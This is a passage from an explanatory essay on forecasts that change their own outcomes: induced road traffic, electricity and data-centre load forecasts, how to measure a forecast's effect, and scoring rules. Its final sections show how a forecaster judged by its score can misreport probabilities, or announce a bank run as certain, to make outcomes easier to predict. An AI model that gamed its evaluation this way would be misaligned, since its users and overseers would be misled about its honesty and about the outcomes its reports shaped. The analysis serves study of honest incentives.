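4. Faster trips bring induced traffic, which is vehicle travel that would not exist without the road. People drive instead of taking the train, visit shops further away and make trips they would have skipped. Later, some move house or change jobs.
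5. The added cars slow the road again, until another trip is no longer worth the time.

Simple traffic models stop at the third step because they treat the number of trips between each pair of places as fixed. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) warns that this assumption can be implausible over 20 to 30 years.

Goodwin cites a 1938 British government study of the Great West Road, which opened in 1925. The new road immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route had, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. Both roads then grew steadily busier.

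Induced traffic changes a road's value as well as its use. Suppose 10,000 drivers a day make a 30-minute trip, and a wider road would cut it to 20 minutes if traffic stayed the same. A planner who assumes fixed traffic expects the drivers to save 100,000 minutes a day. If 2,000 more drivers then appear and the trip takes 25 minutes, the original drivers save only 50,000 minutes. Each new driver gains less than an original driver, because most of the new drivers did not think the trip worth making at 30 minutes. Economists credit them with half the saving, or 2.5 minutes each, which adds 5,000 minutes. The road therefore delivers 55 percent of the expected benefit.

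### How much traffic new roads attract

The best-known estimate of the elasticity, the percentage increase in vehicle travel when lane length grows by 1 percent, comes from *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011). Duranton and Turner compared the length of interstate highway lanes with the distance vehicles travelled on them in 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003.

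| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Areas with more and fewer lanes, allowing for population and geography | 0.86 |
| Changes within each area over ten years | 1.00 |
| Areas whose lanes differ because of old routes and plans | 1.03 |

The third comparison addresses the main objection to the first two, that where governments build roads may depend on a city's growth or decline. If they build where they expect traffic to grow, roads and traffic will rise together even if roads cause no extra driving. Building roads to help declining cities would make the first two comparisons understate the effect of roads on driving. Duranton and Turner therefore predicted where highways run today from three historical sources: a 1947 highway plan, a railway map from about 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. They argue that, after accounting for population and geography, these plans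 and routes can affect modern driving only through the roads.

An elasticity of 1 means that 10 percent more lanes bring 10 percent more traffic, leaving each lane as crowded as before. The estimate of 1.03 has a margin of error of about 0.2. It rises to 1.10 when based on the 1947 plan alone and falls to 0.75 when based on the explorers' routes alone. Earlier studies of whole regions mostly found values between 0.3 and 0.7.

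Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic on the interstates came from:

| Source | Share of the extra traffic |
|---|---|
| More driving by residents | 9–39% |
| Trucks | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

The figure for trucks conflicts with the usual assumption in British practice that a new road changes the routes of vans and lorries but not their total traffic. Goodwin calls this assumption wrong.

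A high elasticity makes traffic forecasts self-fulfilling only if planners build roads where they forecast growth. Duranton and Turner found that the roads US metropolitan areas received depended little, if at all, on how much traffic they already had. If planners gave forecasts equally little weight, c and the response slope were both small, even with e close to 1.

Research from the Netherlands disputes how quickly new lanes fill. *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?* (Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik, 2023) used road sensors to follow traffic for six years after widenings. Traffic rose strongly, but drivers still saved substantial time, and the benefits over those six years covered 40 percent of the investment. An earlier summary of the research from the Tinbergen Institute (2020) reported that traffic on widened stretches rose by 30 percent and speed by 25 percent. *Induced demand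 lower than previously found* (van der Loop, van der Waard and colleagues, 2016) estimated that each added lane-kilometre brought road users benefits of about €587,000 in 2014.

The American and Dutch results can both be right. Widening a road from two lanes to three adds 50 percent to its capacity, so if traffic grows by 30 percent, each lane carries 13 percent less than before. Six years may also be too short for people and firms to relocate. Traffic can also speed up on a widened stretch while the roads around it get busier.

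The size of the effect in Britain remains uncertain. RAND Europe's *A review of induced travel demand* found that new capacity induces travel, but that most of the evidence came from large metropolitan areas in other countries. According to TransportXtra's *Induced traffic ‘doesn’t cancel out benefits of road-building’* (2018), the review concluded that induced traffic will rarely cancel out the benefits of new capacity.

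### Britain's "predict and provide" policy

For much of the postwar period, British governments forecast traffic growth and planned enough roads to carry it, which critics later called "predict and provide". Officials knew that new roads attract traffic. Goodwin quotes a 1968 government manual saying that large schemes often generated 5 to 25 percent more traffic than the normal forecast. But in the late 1970s the transport ministry decided that new capacity made no material difference to traffic except in a few special cases, mainly new estuary crossings. Goodwin has found no published evidence for that decision. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that objectors could not challenge traffic forecasts at inquiries into individual roads.

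In 1989 the government forecast that traffic would grow by 83 to 142 percent by 2025, and published *Roads for Prosperity*, a much larger road-building programme. Five years later an official advisory committee that included Goodwin concluded that ignoring induced traffic had been a mistake.

Goodwin compares the national forecasts with what happened. The figures for 2025 are provisional.

| Forecast made in | Period | Range | Central forecast | Actual growth |
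|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1982–1995 | | 29% | 51% |
| 1989 | 1988–2025 | 83–142% | 112% | 44% |
| 1997 | 1996–2025 | 31–73% | 52% | 22% |
| 2008 (England) | 2003–2025 | 24–40% | 32% | 11% |
| 2011 (England) | 2010–2025 | 23–34% | 28% | 9% |
| 2015 | 2015–2025 | 10–32% | 23% | 9% |

The 1984 traffic forecast was too low. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, shows that traffic grew faster than the forecast range in four of the five years from 1984 to 1988. The much higher 1989 forecast followed these errors. How accurate a forecast appears can also depend on which year is checked. Hansard (1993) shows that a forecast based on 1968 traffic was 20 percent too high for 1980 but exactly right for 1992.

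The long record since 1989 limits how self-fulfilling the forecasts can have been. Suppose that traffic would not have fallen without the roads that the 1989 forecast helped to justify. Then a forecast of 112 percent caused at most 44 percent of growth, and the response slope was at most 44/112, or 0.39. The true figure is probably lower, because population growth and rising incomes also added traffic. (Governments put more emphasis on managing demand from 1994, which weakened the link between forecasts and new roads.)

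Goodwin attributes the overestimates mainly to inaccurate figures for future incomes and population, and to forecasters missing a decline in driving among young people that began in the early 1990s and continued as they grew older. The Department for Transport now requires planners to test road schemes against several scenarios, one of which includes such a change in behaviour. Goodwin knows of no road project whose promoters have used that scenario when seeking approval.

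Forecasts that are too high can also hide induced traffic. National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, used to look for it by comparing traffic on a new road with the original forecast. Suppose the forecast was 120 cars a minute, but regional traffic grew so slowly that only 105 would have come without the new road. If 115 cars come, the road has attracted 10 of them, but the comparison shows a shortfall of 5. Most of the company's evaluations reported no sign of induced traffic. Critics who compared new roads with similar roads that had not been improved found amounts at least as large as the advisory committee had reported in 1994.

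In 2024 National Highways adopted a method similar to the critics'. One of the first evaluations to use it covered a widened part of the M1 motorway. The company lowered its assessment of value for money from "high" to "low" on one stretch and to "medium" on another, mainly because drivers had not saved the expected time. It thought the pandemic had probably held traffic below the forecast, so this case provides little evidence about induced traffic.

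### From a load forecast to an electricity bill

A power plant takes years to plan and build, so an electric utility has to forecast peak demand about a decade ahead. If a US regulator agrees that a new plant is needed, the utility can usually recover the cost from customers, plus an approved profit on the investment, even if the plant hardly runs.

A new road lowers the cost of driving, but a new power station can raise the price of electricity, so building one to meet forecast growth can reduce demand. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. It forecasts 10 percent more demand and builds a plant that adds $150 million a year to its costs. If demand grows as forecast, the price rises to 10.5 cents. If demand doesn't grow, the price has to rise to 11.5 cents to cover the costs, and customers then use less electricity. If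 they use about 0.3 percent less for each 1 percent increase in price, the price settles at 12.2 cents and demand ends up 6 percent below its original level.

Here the price settles because customers respond only weakly. If a 1 percent price rise cut demand by more than 1 percent, each increase would lower the utility's revenue, and it could never cover its costs. *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand*, from the clean-energy research organisation RMI (formerly the Rocky Mountain Institute), calls this danger the "utility death spiral". RMI expects higher rates to persuade some customers to install solar panels and batteries, leaving fewer customers to pay for the grid.

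RMI found that, over at least a decade, US planners had overestimated electricity demand by an average of one percentage point for each year of the forecast, so a ten-year forecast was about 10 percent too high. At the time, US generating capacity exceeded the required reserve by 30 percent.

RMI offers three explanations. The US economy came to use 40 percent less energy per dollar of output than in 1990. Planners also had reason to prefer a high forecast, because unnecessary plants cost money but a shortage can cause blackouts. And utilities could earn a profit on whatever they built.

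This record is evidence against the idea that load forecasts are self-fulfilling. The forecasts helped to justify power stations, but building the stations did not produce the predicted demand. If higher prices discouraged customers, the forecasts may have been slightly self-defeating, though RMI does not estimate this effect. Its figures come from a period when US demand was flat and power was plentiful, so they do not show how customers respond to new capacity when power is scarce.

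### Forecasts for data centres

Data centres have since made power scarce in parts of the United States. Saxena (2026) reports in *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* that they account for a quarter of projected load growth in California and much larger shares in Texas and Virginia.

Adding up connection requests can overstate demand, because a developer looking for one site can apply to several utilities. Suppose a company wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to three. If each utility includes the whole project in its forecast, the regional total is 1,500 MW. If each counts a third of it, the regional total is right but every local forecast is wrong, because all three utilities have planned for about 167 MW when one will have to supply 500 MW and the others none. Counting a third each therefore helps the region decide how many power stations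 to build, but not where to put the lines.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, faces this difficulty because it has no queue of its own for large customers. It relies on utilities to submit the expected load (PJM, 2026). In September 2026, 12 utilities presented proposals, mostly for data centres, for its 2027 long-term forecast. PJM is reviewing them under new guidelines meant to take better account of how likely each project is to go ahead.

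A high forecast could also increase the number of applications for connections, because developers who expect a shortage have a reason to apply earlier and in more places. Those applications can raise the next forecast. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling for the number of applications, but not for the amount of electricity used.

If the forecast load does not arrive, someone still has to pay for the plants and lines. Suppose a utility spends $200 million a year to serve 1,000 MW of data centres, but only 400 MW arrives. If the data centres pay in proportion to their use, they cover $80 million and other customers pay $120 million. If they have signed contracts to pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity they requested, they cover $160 million and other customers pay $40 million. The contracts protect other customers only if the data centres sign before the utility builds and remain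 able to pay.

A minimum payment should also improve the forecast, because it makes duplicate applications expensive. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that special tariffs for large customers and other measures to screen out speculative projects are taking shape. Public opposition to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities earn profits are complicating these efforts.

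Federal rules may also change. In November 2026, grid operators filed proposals with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review. Other proposals covered flexible load, more transparent costs and "bring your own capacity" rules. If a data centre has to supply its own power plant, other customers bear less of the cost of an inflated load forecast.

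Whether new capacity attracts data centres depends on what is holding them back. If a region has many finished buildings waiting for power, a new plant's capacity will fill quickly, like an extra lane on a congested road. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a warning from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, that delays in connecting data centres complicate demand forecasts. Where connections are delayed, demand may be missing only because the grid is not ready for it. But more power would not remove other obstacles. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as well as local opposition, threaten even prominent projects.

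New capacity can also draw a data centre to one region instead of another without increasing total demand. If two utilities each build 500 MW for the same project, the one that wins it will have forecast accurately, partly because it built the capacity. The other will have forecast 500 MW too much, and its customers may have to pay for a plant they do not need.

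## Measuring how far a forecast moved its outcome

Forecast error alone doesn't show how well a forecaster understood demand if the forecast changed the outcome. A utility that predicts a data centre will arrive, and attracts it by building for it, can have a low error even if it knew little about demand. A grid operator that understood demand well can have a high error because its warning prevented the peak it predicted.

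Suppose a grid operator forecasts a peak of 50 GW and the actual peak is 47.5 GW. The forecast may have been 2.5 GW too high, with nobody reacting to it, or demand may have been heading for 50 GW until customers saw the forecast and cut their use by 2.5 GW. The operator can't tell which happened without knowing what the peak would have been if there had been no forecast.

Let Y(f) be the peak if the operator publishes the forecast f, and Y(∅) the peak if it publishes nothing. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one of them happens on any given day. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, use this notation for predictions inside a search engine. The effect of publishing f is Y(f) − Y(∅), and the visible error mixes it with the forecaster's own mistake:

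f − Y(f) = [f − Y(∅)] − [Y(f) − Y(∅)]

Many combinations fit the same forecast of 50 GW and the same peak of 47.5 GW:

| Peak without a forecast, Y(∅) | Forecaster's own mistake | Effect of publishing | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 52 | −2 | −4.5 | 2.5 |

An operator needs the response slope to correct its forecasts, but it needs Y(∅), the outcome when no forecast is published, to decide whether the warnings are worth issuing. The slope doesn't provide Y(∅), because publishing nothing is different from publishing a low number. Factories that receive no forecast might carry on as usual, or they might buy one from a private company.

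### When past records are enough

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when past forecasts and outcomes reveal the effect. The quantity they want is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

E[Y | x, do(ŷ)] is the average outcome on days with inputs x, such as the temperature, if someone sets the forecast to ŷ. The word "do" distinguishes setting a forecast from observing one. Days with high forecasts are also hot days, so comparing them with other days mixes the effect of the forecast with that of the heat.

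Adjusting for temperature does not help if the forecast is a fixed function of temperature. Suppose the operator always forecasts 35 + 0.5T GW, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and the peak always comes in 2.5 GW lower. Two formulas fit these records:

- Nobody reacts: peak = 32.5 + 0.5T
- The response slope is −0.5: peak = 50 + 0.75T − 0.5 × forecast

At 30 °C the forecast is 50 GW, and both formulas give a peak of 47.5 GW. They give matching peaks at every other temperature too, so more years of data would not show which is right. Their results differ only once the operator changes its forecasting rule. If it publishes 47.5 GW at 30 °C, the peak is 47.5 GW by the first formula and 48.75 GW by the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that whenever the forecast is a fixed function of the inputs and affects the outcome, the effect cannot be identified from the records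 without further assumptions.

Three features of a forecasting system can supply what is missing:

1. The forecast varies at random. If the operator sometimes publishes 49 GW and sometimes 51 GW at 30 °C, the difference between the resulting peaks reveals the slope. The records then support conclusions about any forecast that the old rule could have issued in the same conditions, but not about others.
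2. The forecast follows a more complicated formula than demand does. Suppose demand rises in a straight line with temperature, while the forecast also contains the term 0.02T². If the recorded peaks contain −0.01T², that bend must come from the forecast, and the slope is −0.5.
3. The forecast comes in steps, such as amber and red alerts. Demand changes gradually with the weather, so if the peak drops suddenly at the point where alerts turn red, the alert is the likely cause.

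The second method requires knowing how demand varies with temperature. Air conditioning makes that relationship curved, and an analyst who assumed a straight line would wrongly attribute the curvature to the forecast. The second and third methods also require the forecast to have the same effect in all weather. If it doesn't, analysts can use steps to measure the effect only near the threshold.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data, to which they added a simulated reaction to income predictions. They trained a model to predict the outcome from the inputs and the old predictions, then tested it under a new set of predictions. When the old predictions came from a fixed linear formula, including them gave worse results than leaving them out, even with 200,000 records, because the outcome in the fitted model depended entirely on the predictions. When the old predictions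 contained random noise, came from a more complicated formula or were rounded, including them removed nearly all of the extra error caused by switching to the new predictions.

Adjusting forecasts by hand, as National Grid's forecasters did, also means that the same inputs can lead to different forecasts. But forecasters usually adjust for an event that also affects demand, such as a strike or a football match. Unless the log includes the event, the event's effect on demand looks like an effect of the forecast.

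### Varying the forecast on purpose

Random variation in the forecast avoids this difficulty because it is unrelated to anything else that affects demand. Wager and colleagues add a small random number to each prediction before releasing it and check whether later values move with that number. They measured the effect on the model's next prediction, but the same calculation works for a peak. If adding 0.5 GW to the forecast lowers the peak by 0.25 GW on average, the slope is −0.5.

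The margin of error depends on how large the added noise is compared with the ordinary variation in the peak:

standard error of the slope ≈ s / (σ√n)

Here s is the typical variation in the peak that the forecaster cannot explain, σ is the typical size of the added noise, and n is the number of days. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that adding more noise improves the measurement of the feedback but makes the published predictions worse. The table shows this tradeoff for an operator whose forecasts are right on average, with s = 1 GW and a true slope of −0.5.

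| Typical added noise | Days needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Typical forecast error (1 GW without noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 GW | 2,500 | 1.04 GW |
| 0.5 GW | 400 | 1.25 GW |
| 1 GW | 100 | 1.80 GW |

An operator with one peak a day would need almost seven years to collect enough observations at the lowest noise level. A navigation app makes predictions for thousands of roads every few minutes, so it could collect as many observations much faster, although those from neighbouring roads are not independent.

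Wager and colleagues tried the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs. They added artificial feedback to the records and recovered its approximate shape, so the trial shows that the method can find feedback of a known form, but not how much feedback the search engine had. The method also leaves Y(∅) unknown, because small changes around a published forecast show only how outcomes differ between forecasts.

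For a warning that an operator either issues or does not, it can choose the days at random and compare the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculated how many cases such a test needs. If an event has probability p without the warning and q with it, the number in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

where 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suppose the peak exceeds 48 GW on half of all days without a warning. If warnings cut this to 30 percent, the formula gives 46 days with warnings and 46 without. If they cut it only to 45 percent, it gives 766 of each, or more than four years. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small for a given number of cases "regions of indistinguishability". The formula is somewhat optimistic, since it gives the group size at which an average result just reaches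 significance. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and finding it four times in five takes roughly twice as many days.

Operators also have to decide what to randomise. Giving different forecasts to different drivers measures how each driver reacts, but drivers who change route also change the travel times of others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that when people affect one another, changing one person's prediction has a different effect from changing everyone's. An app can instead switch its forecasting rule for a whole city on randomly chosen days. Operators can also stagger the release, so that some regions receive a new forecast a month before others. This works if the regions would otherwise have followed similar trends and if little traffic or power flows between them. For peak load, randomising by customer is more reasonable, because total load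 is the sum of what customers use. This fails if customers who cut their use lower the price and others respond by using more.

Monday's forecast can still affect Tuesday's load, so comparing alternate days could understate or overstate the effect. Keeping the same rule for longer blocks of days and leaving out the first days of each block reduce this problem, but they also reduce the number of comparisons.

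### Accidents and thresholds

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, used errors in US day-ahead temperature forecasts from 2005 to 2017 to study how forecasts affect deaths. They compared days with similar actual weather but different forecasts. Forecasts that were too mild raised mortality, while forecasts that were too extreme did not lower it. They estimate that halving the typical error would save 2,200 lives a year.

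The same idea could apply to peak demand. Suppose two days both reach 32 °C, but errors in the weather forecast lead the operator to predict 49 GW for one and 51 GW for the other. If the peaks are 48 and 47 GW, the slope appears to be −0.5. But Shrader and colleagues also found that electricity use responds to temperature forecasts. A household that expects a hot day may cool its home early without seeing a demand forecast, and that change would be counted as an effect of the operator's forecast. An error that affected only the demand forecast, such as a typing error or a software fault, would provide a cleaner test. The operator cannot use the final forecast error for this purpose because it already includes the response to the forecast.

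An outage of the forecast website comes closer to revealing Y(∅), the outcome without any forecast. This works only if the outage is unrelated to demand, but the website may be most likely to fail on the hottest days, when the most people visit it. Private forecasters also keep publishing, so the outage shows only what happens without the operator's forecast.

Forecasts that trigger action at a threshold provide more regular evidence. The "Spare the Air" programme in the San Francisco Bay Area asked people to drive less when forecast ozone exceeded a set level. Exhaust gases help form ozone, so if people drove less, ozone could be lower than forecast. Cutter and Neidell (2009), in *Voluntary information programs and environmental regulation*, compared days when the forecast was just above the threshold with days when it was just below. The weather on these days was similar. They also used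 traffic in Los Angeles, which had no such programme, to account for changes common to both areas.

The alerts cut daily traffic by 2.5 to 3.5 percent, with the largest fall during and just after the morning rush. Cutter and Neidell found this effect only when they compared days near the threshold. In a simple comparison, the alerts appeared to raise ozone, because the agency issued them on days when ozone would have been high anyway. When only days near the threshold were compared, the estimate showed a fall in ozone, but it was not statistically significant. The study measures the combined effect of the forecast and the appeal to drive less, so it cannot show what the forecast alone would have done.

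Suppliers' Triad alerts in Britain had similar thresholds. An analyst could compare evenings when the forecast chance of a Triad was just above 20 percent with evenings when it was just below, but would need the suppliers' daily probabilities as well as the alerts.

### Comparison groups and models of behaviour

Comparing people who saw a forecast with people who did not is cheaper than an experiment, but the two groups usually differ in other ways. Suppose factories that subscribe to peak warnings use 20 percent less power in peak hours than factories that do not. Part of that gap may exist because factories with flexible machines are more likely to subscribe. Comparing each factory's power use before and after it subscribes helps, provided it did not install new equipment at the same time. On roads, even a comparison between otherwise identical drivers would miss the delays that forecast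 users cause for everyone else.

With a structural model, the analyst writes down how people decide, estimates the costs and preferences involved, and calculates what they would do under another forecast. A model of factories, for example, could include the cost of stopping production and the charge for using power at the peak. The analyst can then estimate the response to a forecast that nobody has published, which comparisons of past days cannot do without assumptions.

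The results depend heavily on how the model represents people's reactions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that a common version, in which everyone is perfectly rational and reacts the same way, produces sudden jumps that often do not match real behaviour. If even a small share of people do not react strategically, the stable points that the model predicts can disappear. Adding random variation to people's responses leads to more robust conclusions. An operator can also test a structural model by using it to predict the result of a small experiment and then running the experiment.

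### Forecasting methods that assume the feedback

Some forecasting research tries to account for the response without measuring it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, propose a method called Feature Performative-Shifting. It starts from the idea that a forecast changes people's behaviour after a delay, and that this behaviour then changes the outcome. The method has three steps:

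1. It finds the delay at which an input, such as how much people travel, most closely resembles the outcome, such as deaths from COVID-19.
2. A neural network predicts that input for the coming period.
3. A second network predicts the outcome from the predicted input and past outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method by forecasting weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States up to eight weeks ahead and traffic readings in Los Angeles up to two hours ahead. The traffic inputs were readings from neighbouring sensors. The table shows the average reduction in error compared with ordinary training of the same networks.

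| | COVID-19 deaths | Los Angeles traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One split into training and test periods | 37.1% | 12.8% |
| Repeated forecasts as new data arrived | 16.3% | 18.9% |

These gains in accuracy are substantial, but they are not evidence of a feedback loop. The networks were tested on recorded data, and none of the travellers or drivers had seen the networks' forecasts. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the data contained feedback from forecasts. They did not vary a published forecast or simulate a reaction to one.

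The method could work just as well if nobody responded to the forecasts. A queue at one sensor often reaches the next a few minutes later, whether or not drivers have an app, so predicting the first queue helps to predict the second. Similarly, people travel less when they hear that infections are rising, and deaths fall some weeks later. A useful check would be to run the method on data with a delay but no possible response to forecasts, such as rainfall upstream and the level of a river. If the gains were similar, they would come from the delay alone.

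### What recorded benchmarks cannot test

The same limit applies to standard benchmarks for electricity and traffic forecasting. They compare a new forecast, g, with Y(f), the outcome that occurred when people saw an old forecast, f. This gives g − Y(f), but the operator needs g − Y(g).

The difference can rank the wrong forecast first. In the peak example, with a slope of −0.5, the operator published a forecast of 50 GW, and the benchmark's recorded forecast was 47.5 GW.

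| New forecast | Error on the benchmark | Peak if the operator publishes it | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 2.5 | 47.5 GW | 2.5 |
| 48.33 GW | 0.83 | 48.33 GW | 0 |
| 47.5 GW | 0 | 48.75 GW | −1.25 |

The forecast with a perfect benchmark score misses by 1.25 GW in use, and the one that would be correct in use appears wrong on the benchmark. For squared error, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' result implies that a model trained on the old records, without the forecasts, has an extra loss equal to the squared slope times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. With a slope of −0.5, a 2 GW change adds 1 to the mean squared error, and a 4 GW change adds 4.

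Zezulka and Genin describe a medical case with more serious consequences. Pneumonia patients with asthma had a low recorded risk of death because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that rated them as low-risk would score well on those records. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to send home, more of these patients would die, and the earlier test would not have revealed this danger. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting the outcome under each possible decision, here with and without admission to hospital.

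Benchmarks remain useful for forecasts that nobody sees, or that too few people use to affect the outcome. To test a forecast's effect, a dataset would also have to include the forecasts people saw, when they saw them, and some variation unrelated to demand. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, benchmark datasets rarely include even the predictions.

### A procedure for an operator

A grid operator could measure the effect of its peak forecasts in the following way, and a navigation company could do the same for its travel-time forecasts.

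1. Log each forecast before its release, with the time, the inputs, the version of the model, any adjustment by hand and the reason for it. Record who received the forecast.
2. Calculate two forecasts every day, one of the peak if the operator publishes nothing and one that includes the expected response. Schedule power stations for whichever case applies that day.
3. Draw up a random schedule in advance that sets the days on which to publish. On some of the published days, add or subtract a small amount to measure the slope. Leave out days when supply is tight. If customers could lose money because a forecast is missing, as they could under a coincident-peak charge, vary the hour of release instead or exempt those days from the charge.
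4. Compare the peaks on published and silent days, after adjusting both for the no-publication forecast. Ordinary margins of error may be too narrow if the operator retrains its model during the trial, because each day's data then depend on earlier forecasts. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops confidence intervals for data that react to predictions.
5. Report the accuracy of each forecast only for the days to which it applies, together with the estimated effect of publishing.

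Suppose the trial covers 100 published and 100 silent days with similar weather, and gives these averages:

| | Silent days | Published days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the peak if nothing is published | 48.0 GW | 48.0 GW |
| Forecast that includes the response | – | 47.0 GW |
| Actual peak | 47.8 GW | 46.8 GW |

Both forecasts are 0.2 GW too high on average on the days they apply to, and publishing lowers the peak by 1 GW. If peaks typically differ from the forecast by 1 GW, the margin of error on that reduction is about 0.3 GW. An operator who had published every day and compared the 48.0 GW forecast with the actual peak would have concluded that the forecast overestimated demand by 1.2 GW. The estimate applies to that year's customers and charges, so the operator would have to repeat the trial as more homes install batteries that respond to forecasts.

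## When a forecaster gains from changing the outcome

A grid operator that warns of a peak usually hopes that the warning will lower it. A firm that earns its money from accurate forecasts can also gain from changing the outcome, even if it has no other stake in it, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. If its forecasts affect events, it can improve its record by making those events more predictable.

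Customers who pay for accuracy can use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honesty pays best if the forecast does not affect the outcome. The best-known one is the Brier score. If a forecaster puts the chance of a traffic jam at p, its loss is (1 − p)² if the road jams and p² if it does not. When the true chance is q, the average loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the loss from misstating the chance. The second is the loss that remains even when the forecaster knows the chance exactly, because nobody knows which days will have traffic jams. If the forecast cannot change q, the forecaster controls only the first term, and the best report is q. With a true chance of 0.4, an honest forecaster loses 0.24 on average, and one that reports 0.5 loses 0.25.

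Now suppose that drivers avoid the road when they hear that it may jam, so that

q = 0.6 − 0.5p

The honest fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance of a jam that results from it, is 0.40, with an average loss of 0.240. If the forecaster reports 0.425 instead, the true chance falls to 0.3875. Misstating the chance adds 0.0014 to the loss, but the part of the loss that comes from the jam's own uncertainty falls by 0.0027, because a rarer jam is easier to predict. The average loss is then 0.23875, slightly lower than for the honest report.

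The penalty for misstating the chance grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the fixed point, while the benefit of a more predictable road grows roughly in proportion to that distance. The forecaster therefore gains from a small enough exaggeration in the right direction, unless the fixed point is exactly 0.5, where a small change in q makes almost no difference to how predictable the road is.

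Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, worked out the best report when the chance responds in a straight line. With a fixed point p* and a response slope b below 0.5, it is

p* + b(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4b)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Chan's straight-line model covers only self-fulfilling forecasts, but the same algebra works for negative slopes. (Chan modelled self-defeating forecasts with a curve instead. For example, a forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win keeps some of that candidate's voters at home and makes the result closer.) The table keeps the honest fixed point at 0.40.

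| Response slope | Best-scoring report | Actual chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.425 | 0.3875 | 0.23875 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.23875 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

In the last row, the forecaster does best by announcing that the event cannot happen, although it then happens one time in five.

### When several forecasts are correct

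At a fixed point the penalty for misstating the chance is zero, so the average loss is just p(1 − p). If there are several fixed points, the forecaster gets the best Brier score at the one closest to 0 or 1, regardless of how it affects people. Suppose drivers fill their tanks when they read that fuel may run short, and that a forecast of either 5 percent or 98 percent would be correct once published. The average loss is 0.048 at the first and 0.020 at the second, so the forecaster scores better by publishing the forecast that makes a shortage almost certain.

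Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version of Merton's bank. A newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The published probability matches the resulting probability of a run at fixed points of 10, 60 and 90 percent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent score equally well, each with an expected Brier loss of 0.09.

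The newspaper can get an even better score with a report that is not a fixed point. If it announces that a run is certain, the curve gives a 94.6 percent probability of a run, and the loss falls to 0.054, the lowest any report can achieve. If it announces that there will be no run, the probability is 8.1 percent and the loss is 0.081. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore announce that a run is certain.

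### How the forecaster arrives at its number

Whether a forecaster exaggerates depends on what it considers when choosing a forecast. In the traffic example, suppose the road jammed on 60 percent of days before anyone published forecasts.

| How the forecaster chooses | Report | Actual chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores its effect and uses the old records | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
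| It refits to the latest outcomes until the forecast stops changing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| It works out how each report would change the outcome and picks the one with the lowest loss | 0.425 | 0.3875 | 0.23875 |

When repeated refitting settles, it settles on an honest forecast, because the forecaster treats the latest outcomes as given each time and can improve its score only by stating the chance more accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule (one where honesty is the only best report), a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. This means that refitting leaves a forecast unchanged only if the forecast equals the chance that results from publishing it. Refitting may not settle if outcomes respond strongly to the forecast.

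Retraining can still end at a bad fixed point. In the bank example, a retrained forecaster that starts below 60 percent ends at 10 percent, and one that starts above 60 percent ends at 90 percent. By contrast, a forecaster that optimises through its effect on the outcome announces a run wherever it starts.

Prediction markets, in which traders bet on the outcome, also produce nearly honest forecasts if no trader is large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for a simple model. A trader who can barely move the market's forecast can barely move the outcome either, so they have little to gain from steering it.

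A firm can exaggerate without calculating its own effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) names economic competition as one way this could happen. If a city tries several firms in turn and keeps the one with the lowest loss, a firm that happens to report 0.425 has an advantage over one that reports 0.40. The advantage is so small that each firm would have to make about 38,000 forecasts before the difference in their average losses was twice its standard error. A firm that forecasts once a day would need more than a century to make that many, but a navigation app that covers thousands of roads could do it in a day.

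### Changing the scoring rule

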